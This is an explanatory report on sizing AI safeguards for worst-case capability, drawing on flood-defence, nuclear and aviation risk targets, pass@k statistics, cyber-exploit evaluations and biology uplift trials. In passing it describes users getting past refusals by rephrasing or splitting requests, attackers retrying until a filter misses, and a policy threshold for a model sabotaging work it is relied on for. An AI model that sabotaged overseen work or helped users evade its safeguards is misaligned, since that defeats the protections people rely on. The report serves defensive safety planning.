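# Sizing AI safeguards for worst-case capability: design levels, tail estimates and safety margins

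## What it means to size a safeguard for the extreme

Sizing a safeguard for the extreme means making it strong enough for the largest demand it is likely to meet over its working life, not just for an ordinary day. Coastal and nuclear engineers work this way because one failure can do more damage than all the ordinary days combined. In AI, a safeguard is any measure that stops a capability from causing harm, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it. AI developers and regulators now have to decide how much such a measure should withstand, and a model's average test score is a poor guide.

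### Load, capacity and design level

The vocabulary comes from structural engineering, and a sea wall is a simple example. The *load* is what the structure has to hold back, in this case the height of the water. The *capacity* is the largest load the wall can withstand. The *design level* is the load the builders intended it to withstand. The capacity can differ from the design level, since a poorly built wall may fail at a much lower load than intended.

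A sea wall should be built for the highest water it will face in its lifetime, which nobody knows when building starts. Building for the average tide, or even the highest tide, is not enough, because storms raise the water further. The textbook chapter *Extreme sea levels* works through 84 years of records from Newlyn, in Cornwall, where the sun and moon alone can raise the sea to 3.0 metres above its mean level. The highest water of the year passed that mark in 28 of the 84 years, so a wall of exactly that height would have let the sea in about one year in three.

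Engineers therefore describe a design level by its *exceedance probability*, Q, which is the chance that the load passes that level in a given year. The *return period* is the inverse of Q, so a level with a 1 in 100 chance of being passed each year has a return period of 100 years. If years are independent, the chance of staying below the level for T years is (1 − Q)^T, and the chance of at least one exceedance is 1 − (1 − Q)^T. For a wall built to the 100-year level that stands for 100 years, this chance is 63%. Reducing it to 10% requires building to the 950-year level.

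How much higher that is depends on the *tail*, the part of a probability distribution that holds the rare, extreme values. At Newlyn the most common yearly maximum is between 2.9 and 3.0 metres, and the years that threaten a wall have higher maxima. If the tail thins quickly, the 950-year level is only a little higher than the 100-year level. If it thins slowly, the difference may be metres. Two coasts with the same average high water can therefore need walls of quite different heights.

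The formula also assumes that the sea in year 100 behaves as it did in year 1, which the chapter calls "a very big assumption", since mean sea level shifts. The assumption is even shakier for AI, because AI models change over months rather than the decades over which seas change.

### Why the maximum grows with use

A model is more likely to succeed at a dangerous task the more attempts it gets, just as a wall is more likely to face an extreme event the longer it stands. Suppose that a model succeeds at breaking into a certain kind of server in 2 of 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, suggests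 pass@10 for tasks where a single success is enough.

Small tests reassure too easily for the same reason. An evaluator who gives this model ten attempts will see no successes about 82% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows formally that when every attempt fails, the standard estimate of pass@k is zero for every k the test allows, although the true probability may well be above zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but the chance of seeing it at least once in a million queries is 63%. This matches the figure for the 100-year wall after 100 years because the formula is the same.

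If the model has one chance in fifty at every task, a hundred independent tries give an 87% chance of at least one success. If it always succeeds at one task in fifty and never at the others, its average success rate is the same 2%, but a hundred tries at one of the others will all fail. An attacker who would be content with any of the fifty can then succeed without much trouble. This is why Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They observe that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where that chance is highest. Repeated tries also help only if the user can recognise success. A hundred recipes for a poison, two of which work, are of limited use to a person who cannot tell which two. Software attacks are easier to judge, because the attacker can see whether they got into the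 machine.

A real case from early 2026 is close to the invented one. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could turn a flaw in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack the computer. It ran the test several hundred times for about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice. The exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. But even with a success rate of about 1% or less, each working exploit cost about $2,000.

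### The average load and the average loss

Designing for the *average load* is the mistake described so far, but minimising the *average loss* is a respectable method. For each possible design level, the planner adds the cost of building to the expected damage, which weights every possible disaster by its probability, and then picks the level with the smallest total. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization*, a page of an engineering textbook, writes the total as the investment plus the present value of the risk.

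Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves. Each extra metre of wall costs 10 million euros and cuts the yearly chance of a flood tenfold, and the wall has to serve for 100 years. One wall protects a city, where a flood would destroy 10 billion euros' worth of property. Another protects a few sheds worth 10 million. Leaving interest aside, the totals in millions of euros are these:

| Yearly chance of a flood | Extra building cost | City: building plus expected damage | Sheds: building plus expected damage |
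|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,010 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 130 | 30.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 51 | 50 |

By the same averaging rule, the cheapest choice is the 100-year wall for the sheds and the 100,000-year wall for the city, which is built for higher water than anyone has ever seen. The city needs such a high wall because a flood does no damage below the design level and near-total damage above it. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) applied this reasoning to Dutch dikes after the 1953 flood.

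The average loss is also flawed, because nobody can estimate it from experience. Behind the city's wall, about 99,999 years in 100,000 bring no damage, so nearly all of the average comes from an event missing from the record. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes the related argument that an AI system with excellent average results can still have rare, severe failures, so evidence of safety has to concern the tail itself. Navaie cites commercial aviation, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but does not apply that target to AI. AI lacks the comparable accident statistics, well-defined list of failure modes and stable conditions that would make such a figure meaningful.

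### Capability, propensity and elicitation

For an AI safeguard, the load is the capability that a user, an attacker or the model itself can bring to bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that standard, a model with a 2% success rate lacks the capability. When sizing a safeguard, however, the model should be treated as having it, because the user can keep trying until it succeeds.

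*Propensity* is how often a model does something it is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that may know how to explain making a bioweapon but refrains. Training a model to refuse lowers its propensity but can leave its capability unchanged. A model that refuses every question in a test may therefore depend heavily on its other safeguards once somebody gets past the refusals. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that scores often fail to separate capability from propensity, because a refusal and a genuine inability to answer can both count as zero.

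*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. Without it, a test underestimates what the model can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It lists partial remedies, including giving the model tools and testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the trained refusals.

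Safeguards meet the load at different points:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests, so that a chatbot declines to explain how to make nerve gas.
- A classifier is a separate filter on what goes in and comes out. It can block the nerve gas recipe even after the chatbot has written it.
- Access limits determine who gets the model at all. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, instead of a general release, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give its skill at building exploits as a main reason.
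- Monitoring follows use over time. It lets a developer close the account of a customer who asks for an attack in twenty harmless-looking pieces.
- Protection of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps thieves from running a copy with none of the other measures attached. A developer might require two employees to approve every access to the file.

Each of these has a capacity, and users do exceed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people sometimes get harmful answers just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

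### Three senses of "capability outlier"

A *capability outlier* is a capability far above what you would expect from the average test score, the average user or the past trend. These three cases call for different precautions.

One kind of extreme is the rare success among many attempts, like the two Firefox exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more striking example in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average, but all 32 in three of its ten attempts. A defender who had planned for an attacker that stops at step 22 would have lost the network three times. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not carry over to well-guarded networks. Testers can catch such outliers by running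 more attempts.

More attempts do not help much when the outlier is a single skill or a single user. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and finding them cost about a tenth as much. An overall cybersecurity score would average the two skills and describe neither accurately. Similarly, an expert who knows which tools to connect, or a customer with a far larger budget, may get results from a model that the typical user never sees, however often the typical user tries. In AISI's simulated attack, Mythos Preview kept getting further as the testers raised its allowance to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and they expected it to improve beyond that. Evaluators can guard against these outliers by testing skills separately and using skilled, well-funded testers.

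A new model can also land far above the trend. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate makes the tasks nearly three times as long and the faster rate nearly six times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether a new, faster one has begun. When Anthropic reran the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6. Capability can also jump between versions of a model with the same name. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos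 Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. Testing Opus 4.6 would not have revealed any of these jumps, so developers have to leave room for them in advance or test again with each new version.

### The order of the work

Someone who sizes a safeguard, or checks another person's sizing, starts by specifying the load, meaning whose best effort the safeguard must withstand and with what tools and budget. Sea wall builders must likewise specify whether they mean still water or water with waves on top. The next step is to choose the design level, which sets how rare it must be for the load to exceed what the safeguard is built for, as the Dutch did for their dikes. AI developers mostly skip this step. Their frontier safety frameworks tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks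 typically set no explicit quantitative risk threshold, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power. It is better to choose the level before estimating anything, because a developer who already has the estimate will be tempted to pick a level that the existing safeguard meets.

The third step is to estimate the extreme, usually from a record too short to contain it, by using extreme-value formulas or trying hard to elicit the model's best performance. The developer then adds a margin for errors in the estimate and for capability gained after the test, as some AI rules already prescribe. Last, the developer builds the safeguard and has people try to break it, to check whether its capacity reaches the design level. The result may send the developer back to the first step. If no one knows how to build a safeguard that strong, or no one will pay for it, the developer can still reduce the load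 by giving the model to fewer people or not releasing it.

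## Specifying whose best effort the safeguard must withstand

The load on an AI safeguard is harder to specify than the load on a sea wall, which is a height in metres, because what a model can do depends on who uses it and how. Suppose a chatbot answers 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. A chemist with a free week and good software may get much more out of it, and a teenager with ten minutes much less, so a developer who records the load as 40% has described neither user.

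### Five kinds of spread

The simplest spread in a model's performance is across repeated attempts at the same question. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about satellite images, counts how often each model answered each question correctly in three tries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged about 40% over all tries on the 226 questions. A user who needed only one correct answer in three would have got it on 63% of them, and a user who needed all three would have got them on 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 89%, with 91% of questions answered correctly at least once and 85% every time. The spread differs between models, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

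What a model can do also depends on how users prompt it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents which experiment to run next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they had knowledge they had failed to use. A user who knows what to hint at therefore has, in effect, a more capable model than one who doesn't.

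Effort is a third source of spread. For example, Mythos Preview got further through AISI's simulated attack when it had a larger token allowance. Someone who steals the weights can also retrain the model at will.

Capability is uneven across subject areas too. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 but trailed the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Counting accuracy stayed between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rose from model to model.

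Finally, later versions replace the model that evaluators tested. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress in six months on a set of elementary questions they had struggled with.

A test average hides all five. Anyone with the question-by-question results can recover the differences between attempts and between subject areas by counting the questions the model got right at least once and by scoring each skill separately. Reanalysis can't reveal the effects of better users, greater effort or later versions, because one group of testers produced the score with one budget and one version of the model.

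### Naming the actor

A specification that covered every possible user and budget would have no upper limit, because someone could always spend more. Nuclear security sets a limit with the *design basis threat*, a written description of the attackers whom a plant's fences, guards and locks must defeat. It covers their number, training, weapons and vehicles, and any help from insiders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, expects power plants to hold off well-trained armed teams who may have an accomplice on the staff, but not an enemy state, since defending the country is the government's job.

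A design basis threat has no return period because attackers, unlike storms, can wait for a night when the guards are short-staffed. The regulator therefore judges what attackers could plausibly muster instead of counting past attacks.

RAND, an American research organisation, applied similar thinking to the theft of model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It sets out five security levels, and each one corresponds to the attackers whom a developer at that level could probably stop:

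- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 stops the operations to which those same agencies give top priority.

Level 5 assumes the same kind of attacker as level 4 but much more effort. RAND describes a level 4 attack as the work of about a hundred people for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, and a level 5 attack as the work of about a thousand people over several years with up to $1 billion. "Secure against a foreign intelligence service" is therefore an incomplete specification unless it also states how much effort the service would put into stealing the weights.

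AI developers have also begun to name actors. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 ties each capability threshold to a particular actor and recommends what the whole industry should do once a model crosses that threshold.

| What the model can do | Whose effort counts | Recommended standard for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | Restrictions that are hard to get round reliably; precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
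| Replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons of this kind | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Even a well-funded team is unlikely to get round the restrictions reliably; security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage important work in which people rely on it | The model itself | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
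| Automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Any user or team, including those with the backing of top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Security roughly at RAND's level 4, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers |

The recommendations go further than what Anthropic promises to do by itself. Against the well-funded team, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses against people with basic training, and to cover more kinds of use. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry standard unilaterally. Anyone checking its safeguards against the policy should therefore ask whether the company has built to the promise or the recommendation.

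A specification also needs a baseline, since the question is what the model adds. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline stays fixed as models improve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, uses a more recent baseline. It describes a small trial of whether Reflection's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

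Comparing a new model with a recent one makes sense if attackers can already get the older model, because withholding the new one would then deny them only the difference. But small differences compound. If each of ten releases gives 10% more help than the last, the tenth gives 2.6 times as much as the model before the first, though no single comparison will have looked alarming.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to turn concern about an actor into a testable threshold. They start with the decision that the test will inform, then choose the threat, the capabilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker, and finally the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The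 official worries only about developers who already work there. Because these developers can already program and don't need to scout the target from outside, the critical capabilities exclude both skills but include moving from one machine to another inside the network. A model crosses the threshold if its code can do this with a high probability of evading standard security software.

For the chatbot and its chemistry questions, a usable entry might name two chemistry graduates with six months and $100,000. They can reword a request as often as they like and use any public software, but they cannot retrain the model. They will switch to any new version released during the six months. One advantage over "40%" is that reviewers can dispute each detail before anyone runs a test, for example by arguing that $100,000 is too little.

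### The strongest skill and the weakest step

Naming the actor does not determine which of the model's skills matter. Suppose a harmful project has five independent steps, and a model working alone succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 78%. If the harm requires every step, the project succeeds with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.10, or about 8%. If any single step is enough, the project fails only when all five fail, which happens about six times in a million.

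Every step in making a biological weapon has to work, whereas one stolen password or unpatched server may be enough to break into a company. When every step has to work, the weakest one limits the chance of success most. For example, a project with four strong steps and one weak step that has a 10% chance of success might have an 8% chance overall. Making the strong steps perfect would raise the overall chance to only 10%, while raising the weak step to 50% would raise it to 41%.

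Developers already use this reasoning. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the method a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a step that holds attackers back, and the developer tests whether that step still holds them back when they have the model. If it does, the developer can argue that the risk stays low even if everyone has the model. When no bottleneck remains, the report suggests simulating a large part of the attack from end to end, with and without the model.

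The argument fails when the attacker can supply the missing step. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's resources to a partly built ladder. A state may have laboratories, materials and staff, and AI fills in some of the missing rungs. In the five-step project, an expert who can do the fifth step 95% of the time raises the chance of success from 8% to 77% with the same model. The model's weakness at the fifth step is no protection against that person, so the safeguard has to withstand the model's strongest skills.

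Retrying has a similar effect. Someone who makes thirty independent tries at the 10% step has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low success rate protects people only if the step is hard to repeat or failure is hard to notice.

Experts can also pick the wrong bottleneck, as the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices showed.

### What laboratory trials can show about the best users

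*Uplift* is how much more people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that whether uplift is good or bad depends on who benefits and for what purpose. Researchers usually measure it by giving AI to some people and not to others, preferably at random, and comparing the results.

Access to language models greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little background in biology eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported improvement of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, which is somewhat larger than the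 ratio of the two percentages.

The models alone often did better still. On a molecular biology test they scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. The pattern reversed on a broad exam of short, difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. On most of the tests, though, the novices did not get the models' best performance, so the safeguards would have had to withstand more from a more skilled user.

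Laboratory work has gone differently. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge would help beginners do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience the use of a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks together modelled the making of a virus from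 its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seventeen. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI having lowered success somewhat or more than doubled it.

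So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost no tokens over the eight weeks to 1.4 million, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, and prior biology experience did not measurably change the effect. Cell culture was the only task with enough successes for such comparisons.

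A null average of this kind still makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 raised a typical beginner's success more than about 2.6 times. That limit is useful for Anthropic's threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds, since most participants were undergraduates and about four in five came from science or engineering. The average matters most for harms that many ordinary people might attempt. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift.

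The same average gives almost no information about the best users. Suppose the models made one beginner in fifty certain to finish and did nothing for the rest. The completion rate would rise by about two percentage points, which a trial of this size cannot distinguish from chance, yet a million users would include 20,000 such people. The trial probably included no one with a rarer talent. If one person in a thousand has it, a group of 77 has about a 7% chance of including such a person.

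Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded experts, and they caution against reading their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

The trial is also a good test of how well experts can spot a bottleneck. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard, because people normally learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Most people failed at molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Only 12 of the 77 AI users completed it, although 56 had requested the right materials according to the original coding, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill.

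In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the laboratory notebooks and found a different explanation. Many participants had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that needs only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

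If all 60 AI users who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have had more manual skill. Even so, a developer who had treated cloning as a lasting barrier would have been relying on an error that newer models no longer make.

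Nobody has yet run a comparable public trial with experts. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for piloting expert trials now, because such trials will be much harder to design. It also says that nobody knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

### One success or consistent success

An attacker who can retry needs a model to succeed only once, while a defender who relies on the same model, perhaps to check every message for signs of an attack, needs it to succeed every time.

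Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in repeated tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between these last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

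Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these questions are harder for AI than everyday ones. The percentages therefore do not apply to other work, but a similar gap can appear wherever a defence depends on AI. Suppose a filter recognises a dangerous request 97% of the time. An attacker who tries twenty wordings of the request has a 46% chance of getting at least one past it, if the attempts are independent.

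More computing power may not close the gap. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. A company could pay for more reasoning in a monitor that watches screenshots, and the monitor could still miss much the same things.

The load specification should therefore use pass@k for the attacker's model, with k set to the number of tries the named actor can make. For a defending AI, it should use the chance of catching every one of those tries.

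## How rare a failure the safeguard should be built for

No safeguard withstands every possible load, so once a developer has described the attacker, someone has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable. Dutch engineers began to set numerical limits for dikes in the 1930s, and the Netherlands later wrote its limits into law. Nuclear and aviation regulators also have targets, but AI companies and lawmakers have set hardly any.

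### How the Dutch chose a number

Dutch engineers used to build a dike to withstand the highest water anyone had recorded at that spot. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder took the high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937, worked out how often they had passed each height, and plotted the results on logarithmic paper, where they fell almost on a straight line. A straight line there means that each extra centimetre cuts the chance of exceedance by the same factor, so Wemelsfelder could extend the line to floods rarer than any in his fifty years of data. A government committee agreed in 1940 that floods have no upper limit of any practical use, and van Dantzig later remarked that a limit of 40 metres would be no better than none.

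The line also shows how weak the old rule was. On the version van Dantzig published, the old record at Hook of Holland, 3.28 metres above the Dutch reference level, had about a 1 in 46 chance of being exceeded each year. A dike built to the highest level in fifty years of records should be expected to overflow roughly once in fifty years. The storm surge of 1 February 1953 reached 3.85 metres at Hook of Holland, a level expected about once in 270 years on the same line. The surge killed 1,836 people and flooded some 2,000 square kilometres.

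The Delta Commission, which the government appointed after the flood, weighed the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, this calculation put the best yearly flood probability for central Holland at 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000. The commission instead recommended 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a water level of about 5 metres, because it considered the calculation very uncertain, expected the dikes to withstand water somewhat above their design level, and doubted that a flood would do the maximum damage. On van Dantzig's line, the water levels for the two probabilities differ by about 80 centimetres. Other parts of the country got looser standards, down to 1 in 250 along some rivers.

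The law changed in 2017. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), the old standards set a water level, which accounts only for the load on a dike, although the dike's strength matters just as much. The new standards limit the yearly probability of a flood for each stretch of dike.

Officials started from a basic level of protection, under which nobody behind a dike should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000. The government aims to reach this level everywhere by 2050, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta decision*. A person's yearly chance of dying is the yearly chance of a flood, times the share of people still in the area it would kill, times the share who would not have left in time. In a small, deep polder (an area of drained land below the water outside), a flood may kill one in ten of the people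 still there. If nobody leaves beforehand, the yearly chance of a flood can be at most 1 in 10,000. Where a flood would kill one in a hundred of those still there and nine in ten people would leave in time, it can be as high as 1 in 100.

If a cost-benefit calculation that values each death at €6.7 million gives a stricter limit, that limit applies instead. For six stretches of dike, officials also considered that a single flood could kill an unusually large number of people.

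### Targets for reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risk to people who live near a plant. Its objective is that an accident at the plant should add no more than a thousandth to their existing risk of accidental death. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, by What is Nuclear, puts that existing risk at about 50 in 100,000 a year, so the plant may add at most about 5 in 10 million a year.

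Tracing an accident from a broken pump to deaths downwind is hard, so the NRC derived simpler limits for earlier stages of an accident. The yearly chance of damage to the reactor core should stay below 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. The NRC meant its safety goals as general guidance, not as a test for individual licences.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aviation regulators started from the accident record. They attributed about a tenth of accidents to faults in aircraft systems and set a target of less than one such accident in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which allows each condition an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American guidance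 for manufacturers, covers how to calculate this average and justify the assumptions and data behind it.

| Field | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch dikes, 1950s | Water above the design level in central Holland | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Dutch dikes, since 2017 | Death of any one person in a flood | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
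| US nuclear power | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Aviation | Any one failure condition that could cause a fatal accident | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The rows are easy to misread because their units differ. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 such failure conditions would have a fatal systems failure about once in 3,300 years. The aviation target is therefore about three times looser per machine per year than the core damage target, although its number is 100,000 times smaller. The looser target is defensible because a crash kills the people on board, while a reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate.

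### Van Dantzig's best height

In the earlier example of the city and the sheds, we picked the cheapest of six walls. Van Dantzig derived a formula for the best of all possible heights. Let *h* be the number of metres the builders add to the dike and *p0* the yearly chance of a flood if they add none. Raising the dike reduces that chance to p0·exp(−a·h), where *a* is the steepness of Wemelsfelder's line. Each metre costs *k*, and a flood destroys property worth *V*.

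A flood is a yearly risk with no end date, so the planner has to convert it into a single sum today. At a discount rate *d*, a fund of 100 million euros that earns 3% can pay out 3 million a year for ever. By the same logic, an expected loss of 3 million a year is equivalent to 100 million now. The total to minimise is the building cost plus the value today of all future losses:

total = k·h + V·p0·exp(−a·h) / d

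Another centimetre is worth building as long as it prevents more expected damage than it costs. At the best height the two are equal, so that k = a·V·p0·exp(−a·h) / d. Since p0·exp(−a·h) is the yearly chance of failure at that height, rearranging gives

best yearly chance of failure = d·k / (a·V)

Suppose each metre costs 0.1 billion euros, a flood would destroy 50 billion, *a* is 2.5 per metre and the discount rate is 3%. The best yearly chance of failure is then 0.03 × 0.1 / (2.5 × 50) = 0.000024, or about 1 in 42,000. This target does not depend on the present dike, but the height needed to reach it does. If the present dike's yearly chance of flooding is 1 in 100, the builders should add 2.4 metres.

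The remaining expected damage, valued today, is k/a, or 40 million euros. It would be the same for a richer city, because the extra height exactly offsets the extra wealth.

With an exponential tail, a planner who underestimates *V* tenfold builds the dike only 0.92 metres too low, because each extra 0.92 metres cuts the chance of a flood tenfold. Van Dantzig needed this tolerance for error because he knew several of his constants only roughly. Using the least favourable realistic value of each, he got a height of 6.73 metres. He considered about 6 metres sufficient, since the constants were unlikely to all be that unfavourable at once.

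The dike height also changed little when Van Dantzig tried to account for human lives. Doubling the value of the material damage implied roughly a million guilders for each person who died in 1953. He mistakenly put the figure at 100,000 and considered even that far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. Smaller sums would barely have raised the dikes. He concluded that the responsible authorities had to choose the factor and that no scientist could calculate it.

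Van Dantzig allowed for economic growth, but he assumed that later generations would raise the dikes only enough to make up for sinking land and rising seas. The chance of a flood would then return to the same value after every round of work, while the value of the property behind the dike kept growing. Eijgenraam called this solution "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. According to *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, planners in a growing economy should keep the expected yearly loss within a constant range, so the chance of a flood has to fall as the potential damage rises. Similarly, if the harm attackers could do with a company's AI models doubled every year, the chance of its safeguards failing would have to halve every year to keep the expected loss constant.

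This reasoning can justify stricter standards in some places but not others. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended raising the legal standards at least tenfold to compensate for growth since 1953, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. But the cost-benefit analysis in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* supported higher standards in only three regions. Van Dantzig's method still works well once corrected. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* adapts it to climate change and repeated reinforcement, and the results agree well with the official optimum for 73 stretches of dike.

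### What a heavy tail does to the answer

All of this depends on Wemelsfelder's line staying straight beyond the data. Van Dantzig noticed that the highest floods were consistently above the heights given by the line. When his colleagues analysed only a group of storms that had followed similar paths, the extra height needed to halve the chance of a flood rose from 21 to 25 centimetres.

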